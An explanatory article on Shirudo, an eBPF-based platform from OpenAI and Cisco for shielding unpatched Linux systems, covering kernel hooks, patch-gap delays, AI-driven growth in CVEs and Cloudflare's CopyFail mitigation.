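# Shirudo: the OpenAI and Cisco shield for unpatched Linux systems

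## What is Shirudo?

Shirudo is an open-source security platform for the Linux operating system. OpenAI and the networking company Cisco launched it on 23 November 2026 to protect machines that have a known security flaw but do not yet have the update that fixes it. An operator loads a small program into the running system, without restarting it, to block the behaviour that an attack on the flaw depends on. The developers call this program a shield, which is what the Japanese word *shirudo* means. A shield is a temporary measure, because the flaw remains until someone installs the update.

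OpenAI describes Shirudo as a way to protect Linux systems while their owners roll out patches. In *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo*, Zorz (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on the reason for it: "finding a bug today doesn't mean you can patch every system tomorrow."

AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, are supposed to write most of the shield code. Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent investigates a flaw, writes code to block it, and tests that code against the attack and normal use. A human operator then decides whether to deploy it. The companies followed this workflow in their own demonstration, where OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a shield that stopped an attack on a running copy of the search software Elasticsearch.

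Some of the launch publicity suggests more autonomy than this. Cisco (2026) writes of "self-defending" security in its press release, but adds that people "keep the keys". Frontier's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo to Govern the Patch Gap at Runtime* (2026) explains more precisely that anyone or anything may generate a shield, but an operator must approve and cryptographically sign it before a machine will load it.

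### Kernels, flaws and patches

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It controls memory, files, devices and the network, and the processor gives it full access to all of them. All other software, from web servers to text editors, runs with restricted access. To open a file or send data over the network, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, which the kernel carries out or refuses. Even an attacker who has taken over a web server has to go through the kernel to read the machine's files. This makes the kernel a good place to put defenses, but it also makes a flaw in the kernel especially serious.

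A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can abuse, often a missing check. For example, a program may read a message's length from the message itself and, without checking it, write past the end of the memory it set aside. An exploit is the input or program that abuses the flaw, in this case a message with a false length. Publicly known flaws receive an identifier from an international catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that software makers and administrators know they mean the same flaw. Java4Shell, the flaw in the OpenJDK version of Java that the Elasticsearch demonstration used, is CVE-2026-114938, where 2026 is the year and 114938 is a serial number.

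A patch is a change to the code that removes a flaw. Installing it puts a corrected file on the disk but does not affect software that is already running, because a computer runs a program from a copy in memory. Someone has to stop the program and start it again. For the kernel, this usually means rebooting the machine, because every other program depends on the kernel. Kernel live patching, which replaces single kernel functions in memory, avoids the reboot for some flaws. Reboots interrupt whatever the machine is doing, so organisations schedule them, and they test patches first in case they break something. Shirudo is designed for the patch gap, which is the time between a flaw becoming known and the corrected software running on a given machine.

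### How eBPF works

Shirudo can change the behaviour of a running kernel through eBPF, a facility already built into Linux. The name is short for extended Berkeley Packet Filter, after an older tool for filtering network traffic. It no longer describes what eBPF does, and Linux developers often write just BPF.

In the launch post *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo*, Thomas Graf and Liz Rice of Cisco's Isovalent team trace eBPF to a problem much like the present one. Linux had become so popular that changing its kernel was slow. Developers had to write each change, release it and wait for the makers of Linux distributions to package it, and each change could make the system less stable or less secure. eBPF let people add behaviour to the kernel without this process. The delay Graf and Rice describe was real, but their emphasis on deploying protections against exploits quickly somewhat simplifies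 the history, since much of the early work on eBPF was for networking and performance measurement. Wheatley (2026), in *Cisco and OpenAI launch Shirudo open-source infrastructure shield to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks*, compares eBPF to JavaScript, which lets a web page run new code inside a browser that is already open.

An eBPF program starts as a short piece of source code, usually written in a restricted form of C. The developer compiles it into bytecode, a compact set of instructions that the kernel can analyse, and a loader passes the bytecode to the kernel.

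Before the kernel accepts the program, its verifier follows the paths that the program could take. It looks for loops that might never end, reads or writes outside the memory that the program may use, and calls to forbidden kernel functions. The verifier rejects any program that it cannot show to be safe. This includes some harmless programs, so developers may have to rewrite correct code several times before it passes. Attackers have still found ways around the verifier, even though it had grown to more than 22,000 lines of code by Linux version 6.11, about eleven times its original size.

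Once the program has passed, the loader attaches it to a hook, a point in running code where an eBPF program can observe or alter what happens. Many hooks are at the start or end of a kernel function. Others are at the kernel's security checkpoints, where it checks whether an operation such as opening a file is allowed. According to Cloudflare's *Live patch security vulnerabilities with eBPF LSM*, eBPF programs can be attached at these checkpoints since Linux 5.7. The feature is called BPF LSM, after the Linux Security Modules framework that the checkpoints belong to. It is very important to Shirudo because it lets an eBPF program block an operation as well as observe it.

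From then on, the program runs every time the kernel reaches the hook. Suppose an administrator wants to stop anyone from starting programs stored in the temporary files folder, a common hiding place for malicious software. The administrator attaches an eBPF program to the hook that the kernel reaches before starting any program. Each time, the eBPF program looks up where the file is and returns zero to allow the start or an error code to refuse it. It can also count refusals in a map, an area of memory that eBPF programs and ordinary programs can share. Detaching the eBPF program restores the old behaviour, again without a restart.

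The verifier checks only whether an eBPF program is safe to run inside the kernel. A program that blocked every attempt to open a file could pass the verifier and leave the machine useless. Someone still has to check whether a shield stops the attack and lets legitimate work continue.

### From Tetragon to Shirudo

Shirudo grew mostly out of work by Isovalent, a company that specialises in eBPF. Its Cilium project manages the network connections between containers, the isolated packages in which cloud companies run much of their software. Its Tetragon project, released as open source in 2022, uses eBPF to monitor programs on a machine and stop actions that break a rule. Cisco acquired Isovalent in 2024, and Tetragon became the foundation of Live Protect, a feature that mitigates vulnerabilities in Cisco's own products.

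Cisco had a practical interest in this work because it has to secure many devices that run custom versions of the kernel. John Fastabend, an Isovalent engineer, spoke about blocking exploits with eBPF at a summit of Linux kernel developers earlier in 2026. The news site LWN covered the talk in *Shielding running kernels against exploits with BPF* and judged that the technique could greatly shorten the response to a kernel vulnerability, but would not be fully effective until the kernel had more hooks. An eBPF program can act only where the kernel has a hook to attach it to, and this limit also applies to Shirudo.

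Fastabend presented again, with a more complete version, at the Linux Plumbers Conference, a yearly meeting of people who work on the lower layers of Linux. It was held on 5–7 October 2026, about seven weeks before the joint launch. The slides for the session, *shirudo*, by Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, already set out the name, the package format and most of the design.

Graf and Rice call Shirudo a rewrite of Tetragon for AI agents. The biggest change is how users tell the system what to do. Tetragon's users write rules in a policy language, a structured format for naming the events to watch and the action to take. People find this easier than writing kernel code, but it can express only what its designers provided for. Isovalent argues that a policy language helps an AI agent little and restricts it a lot, since the agent can read and write low-level code directly. In Shirudo, the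 agent therefore writes the eBPF program itself instead of using a policy language. Fastabend and his co-authors also designed Shirudo's source code for agents, dividing it into small pieces so that an agent can keep the relevant part in view.

Doing without a policy language has a drawback that the launch post does not mention. A policy language limits the mistakes an author can make, and a short rule is easier for a person to review than a program. Without one, testing and the operator who gives approval have to catch more mistakes.

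In their conference abstract, Borkmann and Fastabend (2026) describe Shirudo as "agentless". In security software, an agent is a program that runs permanently on each protected machine, and Shirudo has none. The term doesn't refer to the AI agents that write the shields, which need not run on the protected machine.

In Shirudo, the operator builds, signs and publishes packages, and the target, the machine that needs protection, fetches, checks and loads them (Bisi, 2026). The developers call such a package an upatch, short for micropatch. It contains one or more programs, their data and a description of what they are for. A shield is an upatch that deals with one vulnerability, but upatches can also do other jobs, such as reporting on network traffic.

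According to Isovalent, an upatch can respond to a vulnerability by blocking the path that the exploit needs, replacing the faulty code, or adding the visibility that defenders need to detect an attack. Visibility alone does not stop an attack. eBPF is poorly suited to some flaws inside applications, so Shirudo can alter the application's bytecode instead, as it did in the Java demonstration.

### The partners and the release

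The two companies already had a business relationship. Cisco (2026) wrote in a June blog post that OpenAI had chosen Isovalent's Cilium-based technology for networking and security in its own infrastructure. OpenAI describes its contribution to Shirudo as AI, security and infrastructure research, and Cisco's as infrastructure and security expertise. These descriptions are vague, but the project's history makes the division of work fairly clear. The platform grew out of Isovalent's code and engineers, while OpenAI's most visible contribution so far is the model that wrote the demonstration shield. Both companies have invited outside developers and security researchers to take part.

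Wheatley reports that Shirudo is the first part of a larger Secure Infrastructure Project, which aims to rebuild computing infrastructure so that it is hardened from the start and easy to restore to a known good state after an attack. Graf, Cisco's chief technology officer for security, argues that the industry has treated security as something to add afterwards, and that this no longer works when AI models can find and exploit flaws within seconds. Wheatley also extends the promise of protection to attacks on unknown vulnerabilities. A shield for a single flaw cannot stop these, because its author has to know which behaviour to block, but general restrictions on what programs may do might stop some.

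Those restrictions are among the project's other intended uses. Linuxiac lists system hardening (closing off functions that a machine does not need), security monitoring, and sandboxing containers and AI agents so that each can reach only what its task requires. The list also includes embedded and edge devices, such as equipment in factories or remote sites, where ordinary updates are hard to install. Cisco's press release presents Shirudo as a safeguard for "agentic AI", but Frontier notes that it works at the level of Linux and does not secure an AI model's behaviour, prompts or decisions.

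Anyone can download Shirudo's source code from GitHub. Most of it is under the BSD 2-Clause licence, which allows people to use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. The eBPF programs are available under the BSD licence or the GPL, the Linux kernel's licence. Developers often offer eBPF code under both because the kernel reserves some functions for programs that declare a GPL-compatible licence. Shirudo supports three processor families: x86-64, used in most servers and desktop computers; ARM64, common in phones and increasingly in data centres; and RISC-V, an open design used mainly in embedded devices.

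Frontier reports that Shirudo's repository labels the code pre-release, and Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI, Cisco Unveil Open Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems*, also describes it as not yet ready for production. A protected machine needs a specially modified kernel and a security chip, so most organisations could not simply add Shirudo to the Linux systems they already run.

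## Why do Linux systems stay exposed after a flaw is known?

A fix for the Linux kernel passes through several groups before it protects a machine, and each step can add days or weeks. Attackers can usually read the fix during that time, because Linux developers work in public.

### From the first fix to the reboot

Kernel developers normally fix a flaw first in the main version of the code, known as mainline or upstream. For a confirmed security flaw, this often takes only hours or days, according to *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026). It takes longer when an automated test crashes the kernel and someone first has to work out why. Bai, She and colleagues studied 6,946 fixed bugs found by syzbot, Google's automatic tester, in *SoK: From Crash to Patch* (2026). The median time from the first crash to the fix was 35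 days, but 13% took more than a year.

Syzbot finds bugs automatically, but people still do most of the work after that, often without a reproducer, a test program that triggers the bug. Bai and colleagues found that 45% of concurrency bugs, which depend on the exact timing of two pieces of code, had no reproducer, compared with 22% of other bugs. The lack of a reproducer would also make it hard to test a shield for these bugs.

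Most servers run a kernel based on one of the stable versions rather than mainline. Stable versions are older and receive only repairs, so maintainers have to backport each fix, or copy it into every stable version that needs it. On 15 May 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, released seven to fix a single flaw, as reported in LWN's *Seven new stable kernels with patches for CVE-2026-46333* (2026). An exploit was already public, and another developer had proposed a patch in 2020. Przymus and colleagues found that fixes generally take longer to reach older stable kernels than newer ones, and that a flaw's official severity score makes almost no difference to the delay.

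The makers of distributions such as Ubuntu then add the fix to their own kernels, which differ from the stable ones. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports that security fixes often take dozens of days to get through the stable versions and the distributions, and that some take more than half a year because somebody overlooks them. Adding a fix to an older kernel, known as backporting, can also break things because the surrounding code may work differently. *Kernel CVEs at AWS Scale* (Johnson, Bouron and colleagues, 2026) lists such breakages among the lessons Amazon's kernel engineers learned from two years of handling CVEs.

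That is one reason operators test a new kernel before they rely on it. They typically install it on a few machines, watch for problems, and then extend it to the rest in stages, rebooting each machine. Fastabend and his co-authors cite Cloudflare, which updates and reboots the servers of its global network on a four-week cycle. A server near the end of the cycle can therefore wait most of a month for a kernel that is ready to install.

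The last step, getting a finished fix onto machines, can be the slowest. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how kernel fixes reach Google's Pixel phones and found that they got into Google's shared Android kernel fairly quickly. Most of the delay came between that kernel and the phones. Large server fleets have a similar problem, though phones differ in that their owners cannot choose when Google ships an update.

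Attackers can learn where a flaw is by reading its fix. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 CVEs in all kinds of software with patches on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 97% of cases, developers committed the fix before the CVE appeared, by a median of 18 days. An attacker who watches the code can start work more than two weeks before an administrator who waits for the CVE.

### How much AI tools found in 2026

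Until recently, most AI-generated bug reports to the kernel developers were worthless. A developer quoted in LWN's *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports* recalls that the kernel's security mailing list used to get two or three reports a week. This rose to about ten, but the additional reports were all "AI slop". Since the start of 2026 the list has received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and has needed more maintainers to handle them. Interviewed in March for *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), Kroah-Hartman could not explain the sudden improvement.

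The Shirudo developers illustrate the effect with a figure from Kroah-Hartman's talk at the Kernel Recipes conference in September. Their slide gives the number of kernel CVEs as "~50 per week => ~33 per day". Since 33 a day is about 230 a week, the number has grown between four and five times.

The kernel's own records support the figure. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, counted about 750 fixes with a CVE per quarter before 2026 and about 3,000 per quarter recently, or about 33 a day. Beale had AI models do the analysis and write most of the text, but the data are public and other counts are similar. TechSpot (2026) describes a Kroah-Hartman graph in which CVEs per kernel release rise from about 500 to nearly 2,000. With a release every nine or ten weeks, that is about 30 a day. The rate climbed during the year. In May, Kroah-Hartman had put it at about 13 a day, according to LinuxTeck's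 *Why Linux Kernel Developers Are Turning to Rust Now* (2026).

These numbers count finished fixes, mostly for old bugs. Beale found that the median age of the bugs rose from a little over three years to 4.9 years in 2026, and that a quarter of them were more than ten years old. This probably means that people have become better at finding bugs, not that the kernel has become buggier. Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, joked that it was as if "some random tools got a bit better in finding bugs".

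CVE publication dates can also be misleading. The kernel team published 432 CVEs within about 31 hours on 19 and 20 July, according to a count that Nurpmeso (2026) passed on to the oss-security mailing list in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*. In the same thread, Kroah-Hartman (2026) explained that he had caught up on a review queue after six weeks of conferences and holidays.

There has been a similar surge in other software. Microsoft fixed more than 600 vulnerabilities in July, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

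### How soon attacks begin

Kroah-Hartman's August 2026 slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, give the mean time to exploit as 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026. A negative figure means attacks began, on average, before the flaw became public or had a patch. The slide does not give a source or define the starting point.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports an even steeper fall in the Zero Day Clock, a public dataset of 3,549 flaws with known exploits. The median time from disclosure to the first exploit was 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 and zero for those disclosed in 2025 and 2026. Part of this fall is an artefact. The data end in July 2026, so they miss later exploits of recently disclosed flaws, and rounding to whole days turns a delay of a few hours into zero. *Certifying Ghosts* treats the general direction as reliable but does not attribute it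 to AI.

Both sets of figures leave out the many flaws that nobody exploits. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), between 2% and 5% of the vulnerabilities in each group had public exploit code by 28 October 2026. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Householder and colleagues that found such code for about 4% of 75,807 CVEs. The median time until the code was published was 2 days, and the mean was 91. Most exploits appeared almost at once but some appeared very late, so an average is a poor guide to how long an operator can safely wait.

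A shield cannot stop attacks on a flaw that is still secret, but these attacks are often few and targeted. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. Protection that arrives on the day of disclosure can therefore prevent most attacks, even if it comes too late for the first victims.

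Language models may make these later attacks easier to prepare. Google reported in November that attackers were using these models to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it fixes, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

### Akrites and Patch the Planet

The software industry has responded mainly by trying to fix flaws faster at the source. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, an effort to coordinate repairs to important open-source software. OpenAI and Cisco are among the founding members, along with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the banks Citi and JPMorganChase. Akrites has a shared response team, so that maintainers deal with one partner instead of receiving the same report from ten companies. The team works confidentially until a fix is ready. If an important package has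 no active maintainer, Akrites will maintain it as a last resort.

OpenAI had launched its own programme three days earlier with the security company Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that security engineers check the flaws that AI models find before passing them to maintainers, and help write the patches. The checking matters because, by Kroah-Hartman's estimate in his August slides, even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects.

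Varun Badhwar, head of the security company Endor Labs, says in the Akrites announcement that developers have patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed open-source flaws found in recent months. Badhwar gives no source for this figure, and Endor Labs sells products for managing such flaws, but the claim fits what Bai and colleagues found about the kernel, where people have to fix the bugs that machines find.

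Even a perfect programme of this kind would leave most of the patch gap. A fix that reaches mainline a week earlier still has to go through the stable kernels, the distribution, the operator's tests and a reboot. If the operator reboots on the same day as before, the machine is no safer in the meantime, and it runs the vulnerable kernel for an extra week after the fix becomes public.

Withholding fixes would not solve this, because other people can find the same flaws. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, warned that if you find a bug with AI, "100 other people also found it with AI" (quoted in *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*). Fixing flaws quickly upstream is necessary, but someone also has to speed up the later steps or protect machines while they wait. Pat Opet, the security chief of JPMorganChase, wants Akrites to measure success by "patch deployment,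 not patch publication". Akrites has promised to help critical infrastructure install patches, but the announcement does not explain how.

### The cost of haste

Installing patches sooner with less testing is risky because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. Beale found that every 100 kernel fixes made between 2018 and 2023 led to about eight more within two years, because the first fix was incomplete or caused a new problem.

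Outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 drew attention to this risk. They hit Microsoft 365, the US air traffic authority, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and a classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA). Grantham-Philips and colleagues, reporting for the Associated Press, connect the outages with a wider rush to patch flaws that AI has found.

Only one case provides good evidence for this connection. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after being patched following an October alert about PHP, a programming language used by many websites. "That is what has happened at the NSA today," he said, but the NSA described the work as scheduled routine maintenance.

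Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had been rolling out since the summer, so the fix was hardly rushed. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase a software bug. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the disruptions were linked or came from a cyberattack, and the Associated Press does not connect any of them to a Linux kernel update. The outages are weak evidence about hurried security patching, but they show why operators are reluctant to skip tests and staged rollouts.

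### What the flood means for an operator

The kernel team assigns CVEs very freely, so an increase to 33 a day doesn't mean there are 33 new ways to break into a Linux machine every day. According to Przymus and colleagues, three or four senior engineers review every change in a stable release and assign a CVE to anything that fixes "a weakness or an unexpected result". The engineers don't rate severity, because the same bug may be harmless on one system and serious on another. Meissner (2026), writing on oss-security, quotes the team's own policy, which describes the team as "overly cautious".

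Many of the CVEs concern hardware or features that a given machine does not use. Kroah-Hartman told the list that operators can compare the files each CVE affects with the files used to build their own kernel. On a normal system, this leaves about 10% of the CVEs. At the autumn rate, that would still be about three a day, which is a lot to review by hand.

Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel engineer at the Linux company CIQ, tried to narrow the list further with AI. In a reply to the same thread, Alsawaf (2026) reported using several Claude models to assess all 481 kernel CVEs published between 1 and 23 July. Cheap models removed the obviously harmless ones, and stronger models studied the rest and tried to refute their own findings. Nine serious flaws remained, none of them an emergency for Linux users in general. For example, one allowed an attack from the local network, but only on machines with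 a particular network card in an unusual mode. The exercise cost about $192.

This is encouraging, but the models dismissed some flaws partly or wholly because developers had already fixed them upstream. According to the report, one of these, a memory flaw in KVM (the kernel's system for running virtual machines), had "escalation potential". An upstream fix doesn't protect a machine until the operator installs it, so following this reasoning could lead an operator to overlook the flaws that a shield is meant to cover.

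Official severity scores are not a much better way to identify the dangerous flaws. Alsawaf points out that CopyFail, one of the most serious kernel flaws of the year, scored 7.8 out of 10, the same as many minor kernel flaws.

The number of CVEs is also a poor guide to how many updates an operator has to install, because one new kernel contains many fixes. A single update for the SUSE distribution in June fixed 203 vulnerabilities, 2% of them high severity and 80% low severity, according to Cybersecurity Help's *SUSE update for the Linux Kernel* (2026). Operators could apply all of these fixes with one reboot.

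For most operators, the best response to the surge is to use a kernel that someone actively maintains, and to update it and reboot regularly. Kroah-Hartman recommends this to everyone and expects the surge to last at least another 18 months. Jan Schaumann, who started the discussion on the list, doubted that large organisations could always keep up with the latest kernel. Kroah-Hartman replied that Android does so for billions of devices.

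A regular schedule works less well for the occasional flaw that is serious, affects the operator's own machines and already has an exploit. A shield could be worth the trouble in those cases. If Alsawaf's assessment is right, an operator with none of the unusual setups on the list would have needed no new kernel shields for the CVEs published in the first three weeks of July.

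## How can a small program block an exploit on a running system?

An exploit usually must complete several steps before it reaches the faulty code. On Linux, many of these steps are requests to the kernel, and the attack fails if the kernel refuses one it needs. A shield can therefore stop an exploit without fixing the fault or changing the function that contains it.

Blocking the path in this way is the first of three responses that Isovalent lists. It mostly relies on two kinds of eBPF program. BPF LSM programs refuse an operation at a security checkpoint, and fmod_ret programs change the result of a kernel function. A third kind, kprobe programs, can observe almost any point in the kernel but usually cannot block anything there, so they suit another of the responses, adding visibility.

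eBPF is of little use for the remaining response, replacing faulty code with fixed code. It can keep a kernel function from running, but it cannot generally put a corrected version in its place. For Java applications, Shirudo changes the bytecode instead.

### Refusing an operation at a checkpoint

The kernel's security checkpoints are older than eBPF. Access-control systems such as SELinux and AppArmor use them to enforce an administrator's rules about what each program may do. Before BPF LSM, as Cloudflare explains, anyone who wanted a new kind of rule had to configure one of these systems or write a kernel module, which is kernel code that an administrator can load separately. No verifier checks a module, so a mistake in one can crash the machine.

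Suppose a program asks the kernel to bind a socket. A socket is a communication channel that the kernel provides, usually for network traffic, and binding gives it an address. The kernel first copies the details of the request into its own memory, so that the program cannot change them during the check. If a shield at the checkpoint then blocks the request, the kernel abandons the operation and the program receives an error such as "Operation not permitted".

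A BPF LSM program can only add refusals. It cannot allow something that file permissions or SELinux forbid, so a badly written shield of this kind may break an application but does not give anyone extra access. The rest of the kernel can handle a refusal at these checkpoints because they exist to refuse operations. The checkpoints change little between kernel versions, so the same shield can often protect several versions.

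The kernel has too few of these checkpoints. Kernel developers put them where an access-control system would need them, which is not necessarily where the bugs are. For this reason, Anton Protopopov, another Isovalent engineer, writes that BPF is "far from being a golden bullet". In *Scaling BPF LSM hooks and error injection across the kernel* (2026), he writes that many parts of the kernel have no BPF security cover, including device drivers and parts of the network code. If a driver mishandles an incoming packet, there may be no checkpoint between the packet's arrival and the faulty line.

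### Observing a function with a kprobe

A kprobe can attach an eBPF program to almost any point in the kernel's code. The kernel typically replaces the instruction at that point with a breakpoint. When the processor reaches the breakpoint, it runs the eBPF program, then executes the original instruction and continues. The eBPF program can read the values that the surrounding function is using. For example, if the flaw is a missing length check, a detector can compare the length of a message with the space set aside for it and report any message that is too long.

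A kprobe is simplest to attach at the start of a function, but sometimes the values that matter only appear partway through. The upatch's author can then attach the program at an offset, a number of bytes from the start. This is precise but fragile, because the compiler may put the same line of source code at a different offset in the next build. An upatch for Shirudo can therefore name the build ID, a fingerprint of one exact kernel build, so that machines running other builds ignore it. Fastabend and his co-authors call the build ID "critical" for upatches that use offsets. An operator with five kernel builds may need five versions of the same detector.

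Some functions are not available at all. Compilers often make code faster by inlining short functions, which means copying the body of a function into the functions that call it. The inlined function then no longer exists as a separate piece of code in the running kernel, even though it has a name in the source.

The larger problem is that a kprobe program can do little more than observe. The kernel does not let it overwrite kernel memory, change the function's variables or jump past the faulty line. Without these limits, a bug in an eBPF program could corrupt the whole system. But they also prevent a program that detects an excessive length just before the faulty write from correcting the length.

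The program can send a signal to kill the process that made the request. Tetragon uses this as one way to enforce its rules, and it works well against attacks that need many steps. But the process normally dies only when the kernel is about to return control to it. By then the kernel function has usually finished, including the faulty write, so killing the process is too late if a single write is enough to do harm.

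### Overriding a function's result

An fmod_ret program (short for "modify return") runs just before a kernel function. If the program returns zero, the function runs normally. If it returns anything else, the kernel skips the function and passes that value to the caller. The caller usually sees an error code and behaves as if the function had failed. Kprobe programs can do much the same at the start of a function with a helper called bpf_override_return.

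This method works only on the security checkpoints, system calls, and functions that kernel developers have marked in the source code with the label ALLOW_ERROR_INJECTION, which limits its use as a shield. The label was made for a kind of testing called error injection. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference describe how developers force a function to fail, for example as if memory had run out, to see whether the rest of the kernel handles the failure correctly. A developer who adds the label vouches that the function can fail at that point without causing further damage.

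Many functions cannot be skipped safely. A function may release a lock that other parts of the kernel are waiting for, or fill in memory that its caller is about to read. If an eBPF program skipped such a function, the machine might freeze or use whatever data was already in that memory.

An fmod_ret program can crash the kernel even at the permitted places. Yang (2026), in *Fix Null-Pointer Dereference in kernel_clone()*, proposed a repair for a crash that a one-line fmod_ret program could cause, even though the verifier had accepted it. The program returns 1 at the checkpoint for creating a new process. The kernel first treats the 1 as a failure because it is not zero. A later step recognises only negative numbers as errors, so it treats the 1 as the memory address of the new process, and the kernel crashes when it tries to use that address.

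A program that can change a function's result can still crash the kernel after passing the verifier, so Yang wanted the verifier to reject return values that the caller does not expect. An early version of the fix overlooked functions other than the security checkpoints. The reviewer Jiri Olsa passed on an AI tool's comment that fmod_ret programs can attach to those functions too, and Yang then based the check on the type of error that each marked function declares.

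BPF can override only functions that somebody marked beforehand, and the short list of marked functions makes it hard to respond to a new flaw. In May 2026 the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed killswitch, a separate facility that makes a chosen kernel function return without doing its work. Levin argued that the existing error-injection tools were "no help for a freshly-disclosed CVE" because they have the same restriction.

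Fastabend and his co-authors want to open more functions to fmod_ret. Developers have to do this when they build the kernel, because the permissions are compiled into it. If they marked a function only after finding a flaw in it, every machine would need a new kernel and a reboot, and that kernel could include the real fix instead. They therefore have to mark many functions in which nobody has yet found a flaw.

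This would make precise shields possible in more places, but it would probably also make the label a weaker assurance that a function can fail safely. Nobody is likely to check thousands of additional functions one by one, so a shield's author would have to check the relevant function under time pressure, after the flaw had become known.

### CopyFail at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's response to CopyFail (CVE-2026-31431) illustrates these choices in practice. Engineers wrote this shield by hand about seven months before Shirudo's release, and Shirudo's developers also use it as an example.

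CopyFail, which became public on 29 April 2026, was a fault in the Linux kernel's encryption code that let an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. Programs can ask the kernel to encrypt data through a special type of socket called AF_ALG. They create the socket, bind it to the cipher they want, and then send their data. A defender can write a shield knowing only that an exploit for CopyFail had to create and bind a socket in the same way.

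*How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability* (Arges, Zaman and Islam, 2026) explains that Cloudflare, which has servers in 330 cities, builds a new kernel about once a week and tests it in staging data centres before a four-week cycle of reboots begins. This is normally fast enough, because fixes tend to reach the stable kernels several weeks before a CVE appears. The Copy Fail fix, however, had been in mainline for about a month but had not reached the 6.12 series, which most of the servers ran. Even rebooting every server immediately would have left most of them vulnerable.

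The researchers who found the flaw recommended removing the module that contained it and preventing the kernel from loading it again. Cloudflare's first mitigation ran into a dependency conflict in a staging data centre, and its engineers withdrew it before it reached any production server. Some of Cloudflare's own software used the kernel's encryption and would have broken if the module had been removed.

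Some kernels have the encryption code built in, so nobody can remove it while the kernel is running. The developer atgreen notes that the usual advice for these systems involved a reboot, and wrote a small BPF LSM program, block-copyfail, to avoid one.

Cloudflare already had a tool for loading BPF LSM programs onto its servers. Overnight, its engineers drafted a program for the checkpoint that the kernel reaches when a program binds a socket. The following pseudocode uses the same logic, with a counter and a monitoring mode added for illustration:

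```
each time a program tries to bind a socket:

    if the socket is not an AF_ALG socket:
        allow

    if the program's file path is on the allow-list:
        allow

    add 1 to the count of suspicious attempts

    if the shield is in monitoring mode:
        allow
    otherwise:
        refuse with "Operation not permitted"
```

The first test matters most for safety because it leaves ordinary network traffic untouched. The second exempts the software that had made it impossible to remove the module. The shield does not check for the fault itself, so any other program that tries to bind an AF_ALG socket gets an error, whether it is an exploit or a harmless program that the engineers did not know about.

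Engineers tested the program the next morning and rolled it out that evening, then confirmed on a test machine that the exploit no longer worked. Fastabend and his co-authors put the total time at 26 to 30 hours. This fits Cloudflare's timeline, which runs from the disclosure at 16:00 UTC on 29 April to the evening of 30 April.

An AI agent would probably have saved most of the night spent on the draft. But writing the shield faster would not have shortened the wait of about five hours before Cloudflare's teams began to assess the problem, or the following afternoon, when engineers were finding out which programs on their servers used AF_ALG. The Shirudo developers consider even 24 hours too long for a critical flaw and want to get well below that, which would require faster decisions and surveys as well as faster coding.

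The shield then had to stay in place until each server rebooted into a patched kernel. That kernel was ready for Cloudflare's normal reboot cycle on 4 May, and engineers manually rebooted the servers that the cycle had reached earlier that week. If the cycle took its usual four weeks, the last servers would have depended on the shield until about the beginning of June.

### Broad and precise shields

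There were several places to interrupt CopyFail, some much closer to the fault than others:

| Where to block | Harmless work that also stops | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the encryption module | Everything that uses the module | Impossible if the code is built into the kernel |
| Refuse to create AF_ALG sockets | All encryption through these sockets | Few, if nobody on the machine needs them |
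| Refuse to bind them, except for listed programs | Any legitimate program missing from the list | The operator has to know who the users are |
| Refuse to bind them to the faulty cipher | Programs that use this cipher | The shield has to recognise every name for the cipher |
| Stop the faulty write itself | Almost nothing | eBPF can observe this point but has no suitable hook for blocking it |

Cozystack's *copy-fail-blocker* is a BPF LSM program that runs on every machine in a cluster and prevents any application from creating an AF_ALG socket, whatever the application's privileges. This approach requires no allow-list and little knowledge of the flaw. The program also blocks AF_RXRPC sockets, which protects against a variant of another flaw, Dirty Frag. Blocking an entire socket type can also prevent exploits of related flaws that depend on it, including some that nobody has found yet.

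On a server where nothing uses AF_ALG sockets, this is the best choice, since it disrupts nothing and leaves the attacker few options. It could cause trouble on other machines, because some Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and disk-encryption tools contain code that uses these sockets. Cloudflare also had a service that depended on them. How much a shield should block depends on the machine as well as the flaw, so operators cannot safely use someone else's shield without checking what it would block on their own machines.

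A precise shield can miss a version of the attack. For example, the kernel may accept several names for the same cipher, and a shield that checks for only one would let the others through. Cloudflare's check of the program's file path is a compromise. It lets a known service keep working, but attackers who took control of that service could still reach the faulty code.

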